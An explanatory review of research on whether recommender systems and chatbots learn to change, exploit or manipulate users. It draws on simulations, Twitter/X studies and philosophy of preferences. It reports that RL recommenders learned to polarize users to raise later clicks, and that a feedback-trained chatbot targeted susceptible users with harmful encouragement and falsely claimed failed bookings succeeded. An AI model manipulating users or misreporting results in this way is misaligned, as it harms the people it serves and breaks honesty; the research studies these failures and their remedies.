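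Even with the incentive removed, posts chosen for other reasons can still change the user. Some researchers define incentives broadly enough to include this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines an objective as creating an incentive to influence people if every optimal policy makes their preferences develop differently than if the system had done nothing. Suppose a myopic recommender shows extreme posts because they get the most clicks today, every optimal policy does the same, and the posts make people more extreme. Under the 2024 definition, the recommender has an incentive to influence people, but *Agent Incentives* treats the change as a side effect. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether such a feed has an "incentive" to change its users even if they agree on everything it does.

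### From an incentive to behaviour

A control incentive is a property of the best possible policy, which a real recommender may never find. To learn that showing B leads to more clicks later, the recommender needs records of people being shown B, either by itself or by another system, and it has to connect their later clicks with that choice. If all its training data comes from a feed that showed only A, it can't learn from that data how B affects people.

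Whether a recommender gains by changing its users also depends on what it can observe. In the forum thread, a commenter called Flodorner pointed to Facebook's use of reinforcement learning for notifications. Flodorner argued that this would give the system at least a theoretical incentive to change users' preferences, if the information it used about each user was causally connected to those preferences. Flodorner became more concerned after learning about the system, but added that Facebook's paper left it unclear whether a myopic method could have done the same job.

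A recommender that could learn such a policy may still not carry it out. Training may stop too early, or filters and hand-written rules may keep the relevant posts out of the feed.

Even a system that did gain by changing its users may have arrived at its policy for another reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes a control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would benefit from controlling something, from intention, which concerns the reasons a system chose its policy. In the forum thread, reallyeli didn't use the word "intention" but proposed a way to investigate those reasons by asking whether training would still produce a model that shows just as many extreme posts if they didn't make people more predictable. reallyeli guessed that it would, because such posts also get clicks immediately.

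The learning can also happen outside the software. Google's staff measured how advertisements were changing people and then rewrote the ranking function themselves. Hardt and colleagues count A/B tests among the ways a company can optimize for people's responses instead of for past records. So even a feed with a myopic ranking model can come to change its users to the company's benefit, if the version that wins such a test wins by changing what they want.

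## Testing in simulation whether a learner acts on that gain

A/B testing acts as a second learning process around the ranking model. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated a similar arrangement to test whether an outer learning process could undo the myopia of the learners inside it.

### A myopic learner inside a longer loop

Krueger and colleagues used population-based training as their outer process. It runs many learners side by side and, after a set number of steps, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They first tried it on a game in which a learner's reward depends on its current move and its previous one.

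| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. A myopic learner would defect, so cooperation is the warning sign. It means giving up reward now for a better position later, as a recommender would by showing item B.

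On their own, the myopic learners defected almost every time. Inside the outer loop, they often cooperated when the population was large and the loop compared its members frequently. The researchers hadn't changed the reward each learner was trained on.

The outer loop's longer time horizon explains part of this, but some learners cooperated even when the loop compared them after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to collect the benefit of its own earlier move, and the outer loop then copies that learner. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings, also cooperated in 10 of 30 runs with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. It did so only when the researchers gave it a favourable start.

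They then simulated a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click on, and the outer loop selected among 20 such networks for accuracy every ten steps. Two hand-written rules changed the users. Seeing an article always made a user more interested in that type, and users came back more often when the top article suited them.

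With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, users' interests moved faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated the audience. The extra drift appeared only in networks with more than 60 percent accuracy, and in less accurate networks the outer loop reduced drift.

Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the simulation, so they show only that the outer loop can increase it. Some of the change also involved no preference shift, because a feed becomes more accurate when its hard-to-predict users leave. And population-based training is an unusually strong outer loop, since it copies a winning network's parameters directly. Still, the result shows that an auditor can't establish that a feed is myopic from the ranking model's reward alone, and also needs to know how the company chooses between models.

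### A recommender that polarizes first

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) tested a recommender that plans ahead. They define user tampering as raising future engagement by changing the user's preferences or opinions. Their causal diagram adds a variable for interests that the software can't observe. Suppose Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The software's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Recommendations can change these hidden interests, which affect later clicks, so the diagram allows a control incentive.

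That makes tampering possible to learn. For Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender exploits this possibility if, in at least one situation, the same training would have led it to choose differently in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. This comparison is demanding, but it could give false positives. Users whose tastes drift click differently from users whose tastes stay the same, so even a myopic learner might choose differently in the two worlds.

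In the simulation, each user receives 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender earns a point for every click, and later clicks count almost as much as earlier ones. Its inputs are the number of posts it has shown from each source and the number the user has clicked on. One of the five users, "strong left", starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance of clicking on any other post.

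Kasirzadeh and Evans hard-coded the polarization of their simulated users. When a left-leaning user sees a right-wing post, the program multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping that chance at 75 percent. The rule for right-leaning users mirrors this, and centrists don't react. They based the rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarized, but say the rule greatly simplifies those findings.

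The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried out sources to learn what the user was like. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. After that, it showed them left-wing posts and collected the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrist users centrist posts. It used the same strategy with users who weren't part of its training.

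In the forum discussion of Russell's argument, reallyeli proposed checking whether an algorithm would pass up likely clicks to polarize someone. The algorithm in this simulation did. With a hypothetical polarization factor of 1.05, showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks but raises her chance of clicking on each later left-wing post from 0.40 to 0.42. This gains clicks overall only if more than 15 such left-wing posts follow, which is why the algorithm did it early.

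Kasirzadeh and Evans used the simple form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the best policy, whereas the neural-network version used in industry might have settled on a harmless one. Their experiment therefore shows that the best policy in this simulation involves tampering, but not that a commercial system would find that policy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with the source that had earned the most clicks per post. It got about as many clicks in total. They find this alarming, because the learner kept settling on tampering when less harmful policies did about as well. The result also supports zdgroff's doubt about the size of the gain, since planned tampering earned little extra even in a simulation that rewarded it. But the comparison is imperfect, because about a third of the alternative's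 random posts would have come from the opposing side, so it polarized partisans a little by accident.

### Learning to pick out the susceptible

A harmful strategy might be much harder to find for a chatbot, which has countless possible replies, than for a recommender choosing among three sources. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users.

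In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers made only 2 percent of these users likely to reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, but gave everyone else suitable advice. In another setting, a chatbot's tool for booking trips failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, it stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip.

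These results count against the idea that a learner would never come across such strategies or would miss a rare opportunity amid the noise. They are weaker evidence about preference shifts, because the therapy chatbot exploited wishes that users already had. The conversations were all with simulated users and lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the harm didn't increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method and may be right, but they still have no evidence of long-range planning.

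### Scoring how far a policy moves people

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one in the same simulated world. The researchers represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, with all users starting near 130 degrees. At each step, a user picks an item from a list, and her preferences then move towards whatever preferences would be convenient given what she expects the feed to offer. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. They also added two regions of the circle where users choose less randomly, so a recommender could gain by moving people there.

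To decide whether a shift is worrying, Carroll and colleagues compare it with "safe shifts", meaning changes that they trust not to be especially harmful. They use two crude versions. In one, the user keeps her initial preferences. In the other, her preferences develop as they would under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. The distance from a safe shift is

distance = sum over all steps of (value of the chosen item to the user as she now is − value of the same item to the user under the safe shift)

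If a feed has turned a chess fan into a football fan, she now values football clips much more than she would have before, so the distance is large.

| Value of the items chosen, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's actual preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Her initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Her preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
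| Total reported | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The paper's headline comparison is that the long-horizon recommender's total is 35 percent below the myopic one's. That figure depends on weighting all three rows equally, and the total includes engagement, where the long-horizon recommender did better. Subtracting the second and third rows from the first gives distances of 7.57 and 8.58 for the long-horizon recommender, and 3.72 and 3.70 for the myopic one, so planning roughly doubled both distances.

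The myopic distances are far from zero. The myopic recommender pushed users towards the same part of the circle as the long-horizon one, but less strongly, while random recommendations let them drift the opposite way. So even if users' preferences converge in this simulation, we can't conclude that the recommender was planning.

"Distance from initial preferences" is a loose name for this measure, which can be negative. With the penalty, it is −0.93, because the chosen items would have suited the user's initial preferences better than her new ones. Her preferences have changed, yet this scores better than no change would.

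A platform can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. The model still ranked the penalized long-horizon recommender above the unpenalized one. But it estimated the unpenalized one's total at 8.91 when the true total was 6.33, so a platform relying on it would have underestimated the problem.

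### Drift without planning

A myopic recommender can change people because each clip it shows affects how the user responds to later ones. Suppose a woman clicks on chess clips with probability 0.51 and football clips with probability 0.50, and each clip she sees raises her probability of clicking on that subject by 0.01. The recommender shows chess because she is slightly more likely to click on it. That widens the gap, so it shows chess again. After 20 clips the probabilities are 0.71 and 0.50, although the recommender chose each clip only to maximize the chance of the next click.

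If football had started slightly ahead, she would have become a football fan. The direction of drift depends on the initial lead, not on which taste would eventually get more clicks. A planner would push her towards that taste even if it started behind. Researchers could use this difference to distinguish planning from drift, at least in a simulation where they can set the starting point.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) analyses mathematically when such loops drive a user's interests to extremes. A perfectly accurate model often does this quickly, so better prediction can make the drift worse. Showing some items at random slows the drift, and so does having a large stock of items. The best remedies in the analysis are to keep showing random items and to grow the stock at least linearly with time.

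Feedback can also affect the training data. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) simulates recommenders that learn from clicks that their earlier recommendations helped produce. *T-RECS* (2021), which describes a simulation tool, explains that the experiment compares systems trained once with systems trained repeatedly. The simulated users know only roughly how much they will enjoy an item, and they pay more attention to items near the top of the list. Their behaviour becomes more alike without a matching gain in how much the items are worth to them. This can happen without any change in taste, as when two people with different tastes watch the same film because it is at the top of both their lists.

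### Repairs and what they cost

A myopic recommender has no reason to invest in the user, but an outer loop can remove this protection without engineers noticing. Krueger and colleagues tried to restore it with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner gets the later reward for its actions. In the game, this reduced cooperation almost to the level of learners without an outer loop, although small populations compared after every round still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Context swapping didn't work in the news simulation because the audiences had become different from one another, so what a network learned from one was partly wrong for the next.

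Myopia also has drawbacks, as Facebook's notifications showed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* distinguishes three effects of a longer horizon: the system has time for kinds of influence that take several steps, it has time to benefit from them, and its score includes the later harms of influence. Shortening the horizon reverses all three, so it can remove one harmful kind of influence but bring back another, such as clickbait.

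Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise in which several models share the decision. The model that represents users' engagement would not use reinforcement learning, while those that represent creators or society could plan ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans haven't tested this, and the user model could still cause the same drift as myopic systems.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose letting a system plan without counting any gain that comes from changing the user. They illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10 points. The proposed method scores each action as though the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path for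 1 point. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent can take the short path.

For a recommender, this means scoring posts as though the user's preferences had developed under some default, such as random recommendations. Everitt and colleagues proposed a fixed model of the user, which is the special case where her preferences never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that with a fixed model, someone who took up politics on her own would keep getting hardly any political posts. A default that develops over time is more flexible, but it requires a good forecast of how people would have changed.

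Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions of the repair in Krueger's news simulation. All three reduced the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and none meaningfully harmed accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. The repair therefore depends on what they call stability, meaning that side effects are unlikely to be bad when nobody is aiming at them. They think people's political views may be fairly stable, but the repair would fail if the posts a person finds most interesting happened to be the ones that radicalize her.

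Carroll and colleagues' penalty also applies to side effects, because it lowers the score for unsafe shifts whatever caused them. With the penalty, engagement fell 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the myopic recommender's. Few companies would accept that loss voluntarily, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight. The penalty also discourages good changes, such as a growing interest in physics that the user would never have developed from random clips. Random recommendations are also a doubtful model of how users would change naturally, because on a platform full of furious posts, a random feed would be full of them too.

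### Whose approval counts

Whether users endorse a change can depend on when they are asked, and asking them afterwards rewards any change that also produces approval. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and approves of what the assistant did, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

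Asking people for their preferences only beforehand can also go wrong. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed only his original wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable. The paper compares eight answers to the question of whose preferences a system should serve.

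| Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Ignores her earlier objections |
| The user's at the start | Can lock her in, or make her later self unhappy |
| Those she would have developed without the system | Rules out helping her improve on them |
| The user's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only doing nothing |
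| The user's now, counting only the next reaction | Can still influence her, and works less well |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it |
| All those she could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing |

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks is closest to the first row. The rule in the last row is the nearest to a vote among the user's possible selves, since it accepts a policy only if none of them would rate its results below those of having no system. The paper gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Under the first row, a system that counts results over at least three steps converts him, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his initial dislike. Under the last row, the system does nothing, because his present self would rate being converted below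 having no system.

The paper adds that the same numbers can also describe a case that seems harmless. If they described piano lessons, which a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, the veto would look like a mistake. No formula that uses only the numbers can distinguish the two cases, so a platform that asked its users would still have to decide which answers to trust.

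### What the simulated users take for granted

The simulations make different assumptions about how people respond to a post. In Krueger's simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's, partisans who see the other side's posts become more interested in their own side's. Ten right-wing posts would increase a left-wing user's interest in right-wing posts in the first simulation and in left-wing posts in the second. A recommender that learned in the second to polarize left-wing users by showing them right-wing posts could therefore end up converting them in the first.

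The strength of the response is also a guess, and the result can depend on it. With the invented factor of 1.05, a right-wing post increased total expected clicks if more than 15 left-wing posts followed. With a factor of 1.02, the strong-left user's chance of clicking would rise only from 0.400 to 0.408, and it would take 38 later posts to make up for the clicks lost on the right-wing one. The session has only 30 posts, so the best policy would never polarize her on purpose. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they set up their world so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like that.

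A simulation can still refute a general claim by providing a single counterexample, as Krueger's game does for the claim that a myopic reward guarantees myopic behaviour. Simulations are also good for comparing methods, since researchers know their simulated users' preferences and can check a measure against them. Simulations can't measure how much TikTok changes its users, because researchers set the size of that effect themselves.

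Carroll and colleagues' method of learning from records would replace some of these guesses with data. A platform could train a model of its users on its logs, predict how people would behave under a new feed, and then try that feed on a small group. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that the model describes behaviour correctly, but weaker evidence that it describes preferences correctly, because inferring preferences from clicks requires an assumption about how people choose. If that assumption is wrong, the model might predict a user's clicks well and still be wrong about whether she wants what she clicks on.

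## Telling exploited impulses from changed preferences

People often click on things they would rather not watch, and a feed can gain from that without changing what they want. Suppose a woman means to watch a few cooking videos before bed, but an hour later she is watching strangers quarrel. She may have come to want quarrels, or she may want what she wanted last year and the feed has found something she can't easily scroll past. In the second case, the feed exploits an impulse without changing her preferences.

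An exploited impulse and a changed preference can both explain the same viewing record. A recommender needs a long horizon to gain from changing a viewer's preferences, but even one that optimizes only for immediate engagement can exploit an impulse on her first evening. The fixes proposed for preference shifts may not prevent this exploitation. If engineers rewarded the recommender according to a fixed model of her original clicks, that model would correctly predict that she clicks on quarrels, and the recommender would keep showing them.

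### Long sessions that do the user little good

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a user to a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. A kind host might refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. Their mathematical model describes a platform whose operators want only to make users happy but can observe only what users do.

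In the model, two processes control each user. "System 1" is impulsive, while "system 2" looks ahead, and the researchers treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. She watches items one after another, and four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is what she would have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
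- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that she would like to leave, but she stays for as long as system 1 is hooked. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W. Therefore:

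session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 foresees this and she doesn't open the app. With the invented values v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, raising only the moreishness gives:

| Moreishness (p) | Average session length | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 items | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 items | 0 |
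| 0.9 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

A platform that took longer sessions as a sign of happier users would keep raising the moreishness of its content, meaning how much it makes a user want more. It might see a user's sessions double and then lose her without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit.

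Sessions can also get longer because the content improves. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 8/9, she watches nine items and her benefit is 9. With p and q both at 0.8, she also watches nine, but her benefit is 1. The platform can't tell these cases apart by session length.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since a clip that hooks people may also be worth watching. If each item's value rose with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, her benefit would climb from 5 to about 6.5 when p reached 0.55. Beyond that point it would fall, while her sessions kept getting longer. Engagement can also be a misleading measure of benefit when no impulse is involved. For example, someone may have to sit through a long series of instructional videos because the platform didn't show them the short one that would have answered their question.

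In this model, what a user watches doesn't alter her later tastes. Kleinberg and colleagues contrast this with models of addictive substances, in which past consumption changes what a person gets from the next dose. The model shows that long sessions, regret and sudden quitting can all occur without a change in preferences, so none of them is evidence of such a change. It can't show that real feeds leave preferences alone, because it assumes that tastes are fixed.

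### Asking users about the posts they saw

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined whether reactions and considered wishes differ on a real platform. They studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's algorithmic feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

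Readers rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary), but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left readers angrier, by 0.37. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed.

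These results support part of the complaint "the algorithm wants me angry", because the political tweets in the algorithmic feed made people angrier than those in the chronological one. But across all tweets, the algorithmic feed made readers feel happier as well as more angry, sad and anxious, and on balance they slightly preferred its tweets, so the results don't suggest that it serves people badly overall.

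Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithmic feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A feed that follows people's considered wishes may therefore be more one-sided than one that follows their impulses. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility to the other side fell sharply and the reader's own side gained no extra exposure. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

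The participants came from a website for paid online work and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Rating twenty tweets in a row is also tiring, and people may answer differently seconds after reading a tweet than they would the next morning.

### Values, and replies to disliked posts

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their values instead of about individual posts. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and partisanship. Participants answered a questionnaire on 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and installed a browser extension that collected their For You and Following feeds. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes the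 paper's main figures.

People followed accounts whose posts reflected their stated values. But the values in the posts that X's algorithm tended to amplify correlated negatively with the user's own, so a post that conflicted with a user's values was more likely to reach their For You feed than one that matched them.

The researchers trace this mainly to replies, which made up only 6.8 percent of interactions but were where people most clearly engaged with posts that conflicted with their values. X's formula also weighted replies heavily. On this account, a user argues with a post she dislikes, the predictor learns that she replies to such posts, and she gets more of them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's summary, goes further and says that users engage more with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable. That seems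 too broad if the mismatch is concentrated in such a small share of interactions.

The study is observational. It did not vary the weight of replies or randomly assign users to different feeds, so its data fit the feedback loop but don't prove it. For example, the pattern was stronger among Democrats, and Epstein told 404 Media that this might be because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats are more willing to reply to posts they disagree with. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, accepted that angry replies used to lead to people seeing more of the same kind of post. He said that X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts a fifteenfold boost, and that this cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. 404 Media gives no data to support his account.

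A conflict with someone's values is also weaker evidence that a recommender serves them badly than a "no" to Milli's question. Someone who values tolerance may think that replying to an intolerant post is time well spent. Epstein speculates that many people care about seeing diverse content, which the 19 values don't capture.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers gave users controls for weighting the values they wanted in their feeds. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from the engagement-ranked ones. So people with suitable controls do ask for a different feed, but it would take a longer trial to show whether they keep using it.

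### Setting limits on oneself

Someone whose considered preferences had shifted towards scrolling would have no reason to stop herself from doing it, so voluntary limits are a useful test. The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) let participants set screen-time limits on their phones that they couldn't easily override. According to Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article on recommenders and authenticity, 78 percent set binding limits and kept using them through the final weeks without being paid to. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. The economists concluded that people consume more digital media than they would have chosen in advance.

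This is better evidence of an impulse than a survey complaint, because the participants gave something up. But it doesn't identify the recommender as the cause, since people might set the same kind of limit on a card game. Only an experiment that varied the ranking could show how many of those 22 minutes were due to it. The limits also don't rule out a preference shift, because a feed might have changed what a person likes to watch and also kept her watching for too long.

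Polls are harder to interpret. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 percent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 percent preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, however, 44 percent preferred algorithmic feeds and 38 percent preferred chronological ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which covered what appears to be the same poll in late August, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it.

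That would be a preference shift, but people who already liked algorithmic feeds may also use social media more. Sky TG24 adds that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age, so the heaviest users may also be younger than the rest. A poll taken once can't separate these explanations. Asking people what they enjoy doesn't settle the matter either. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in five Americans favour stronger oversight of social media companies*, 70 percent of Americans said they enjoyed social media, but people who enjoy the first twenty minutes of scrolling can still regret the next forty.

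### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as the desire to smoke, from second-order desires, which are desires about other desires, such as the wish not to want a cigarette. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design, because they learn mainly from behaviour that doesn't reveal those desires.

Brown imagines skipping one video and stopping at the next for twelve seconds. He might like such videos and want more, or he might have found this one eye-catching but a waste of time. He might have hated it and been unable to look away, or his spouse might have started talking to him. The record is twelve seconds in every case, so it doesn't show why he stopped. The economist Amartya Sen made the same point in the 1970s. Brown illustrates it with an observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette and can't tell whether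 he is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

"By design" is a little strong. Some platforms use surveys, and pressing "Not interested" is better evidence of a person's wishes than twelve seconds of watching. Impulses and considered wishes also often match, as the ratings in Milli's study suggest for nonpolitical tweets. But Brown is right that more data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because even a perfect forecast of how long a person will watch wouldn't show whether they want to.

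*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) makes a broader criticism of how researchers justify the recommenders they build. These researchers usually say that their systems estimate people's preferences and use the estimates to recommend good items. Khosrowi and Beck reply that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that decades of behavioural research have contradicted.

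Behaviour is even weaker evidence when recommendations have helped to produce it. Suppose a feed shows a man 90 football clips and 10 chess clips, and he watches 45 of the football clips and 6 of the chess clips. His history contains more than seven times as much football, although he was more likely to watch a chess clip he was shown (60 percent against 50). An engineer can correct for the unequal exposure by dividing the number of clips watched by the number shown. But if the first few dozen football clips made him fonder of football, the feed partly produced the 50 percent rate, and the engineer can't tell from his history what the rate would have been otherwise.

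Asking him what he wants on reflection isn't a complete remedy, because considered wishes also change. Brown cites psychological research in which some preferences form only when people are asked about them. He also describes an imaginary woman, Farah, who sees herself as a progressive Muslim but notices that her feed is full of posts for conservative Muslims. She concludes that she behaves like a conservative, and starts avoiding her conservative relatives. But she may be seeing the posts because she lives in a neighbourhood with many Muslims. A possibly false folk theory has changed what Farah wants, even if no post appealed to an impulse and the recommender gained nothing from the change.

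### Observations that would separate the two

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they want to spend on a platform and comparing the answer with how long they actually spend. In the example with p = 0.8, the user wants five items and watches nine. The four extra items equal p/(1 − p), so the platform could calculate p from them. It could also ask users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction first rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but very moreish. The platform could also test the effect of inserting breaks, which in their model may greatly shorten a hooked user's sessions and leave her better off.

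These methods detect an exploited impulse at one moment. If researchers follow the same people over time, the two explanations lead to different expectations:

| Observation | If the feed exploits an impulse | If the feed changes preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on the first day | Changes at once | Changes little, then more with exposure |
| What she says in advance she wants to watch | Stays the same and differs from what she watches | Moves towards what she watches |
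| A break in the feed | She often leaves and is glad to | She usually carries on |
| Choices from an unranked list, weeks after the feed is off | Return to what they were | Stay changed |

In the second row, regret falls as people come to want what they watch. A platform that measured only regret would therefore mistake this change in preferences for better service.

The last row is the most informative, but switching off a feed's algorithm doesn't remove all of its influence. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so its influence carries over into their chronological feeds. This makes it harder to interpret an experiment on X by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports that turning the algorithm on moved some political opinions. Turning it off had no comparable effect, according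 to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). This result would be expected if the algorithm had changed people lastingly, but also if they were still reading accounts they had found through it. Using an unranked list of unfamiliar posts would avoid the problem.

Such a test could also show that both explanations are partly right. Months after leaving the feed, the woman who meant to watch cooking videos might still choose videos of quarrels from the list and still say she wishes she didn't. The feed would then have left her considered preference unchanged but strengthened the impulse that conflicts with it.

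## Measuring what deployed recommenders do to people

Researchers have mostly measured ratings in a laboratory, the videos that a platform offers to scripted accounts, and survey answers after minutes or weeks of exposure. These are easier to observe than what a person would choose from an unranked list months later. Few of them are preferences, so a large effect on one may be weak evidence about whether a feed changes what people want.

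Clicks on recommendations overstate a recommender's effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of people who visit Amazon for winter gloves and click on a recommended winter hat. Some of them would have searched for a hat anyway. Estimates that recommenders produce roughly 10 to 30 percent of a site's activity include all such clicks, so they are probably too high, possibly by a large amount. A proper estimate has to compare what people did with what they would have done without the recommendation.

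Researchers can make that comparison in several ways. In a laboratory they control everything a person sees, but the setting is artificial. Scripted accounts show what a real platform recommends, but not whether the recommendations change people's opinions. On an imitation of YouTube, people choose among real recommendations, but usually for less than an hour. Experiments on people's own feeds come closest to ordinary use and can run for weeks.

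### Ratings pulled towards a number

The laboratory work began with *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley and colleagues, 2003), which tested whether a displayed prediction influences the opinion it is supposed to predict. Users of the film site MovieLens re-rated films while the site showed predictions that the researchers had randomly raised, lowered or left alone. According to Sami's lecture slides, *Explanations and Interface Variations* (2009), people were consistent about 60 percent of the time when they re-rated a film, and their new ratings shifted in the direction of the altered predictions. Sami adds that such manipulation can partly sustain itself, since the system learns from the ratings it has influenced. But users could also tell that something was wrong with the predictions.

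These people were remembering films, so the prediction may have affected only their memories. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, had people watch something new. In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it out of five. Most of them also saw a rating that the researchers had made up but presented as a recommender's prediction for them.

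| Prediction shown | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 4.5, before the episode | 3.48 |
| 4.5, after the episode | 3.43 |
| None | 3.22 |
| 1.5, after the episode | 2.88 |
| 1.5, before the episode | 2.78 |

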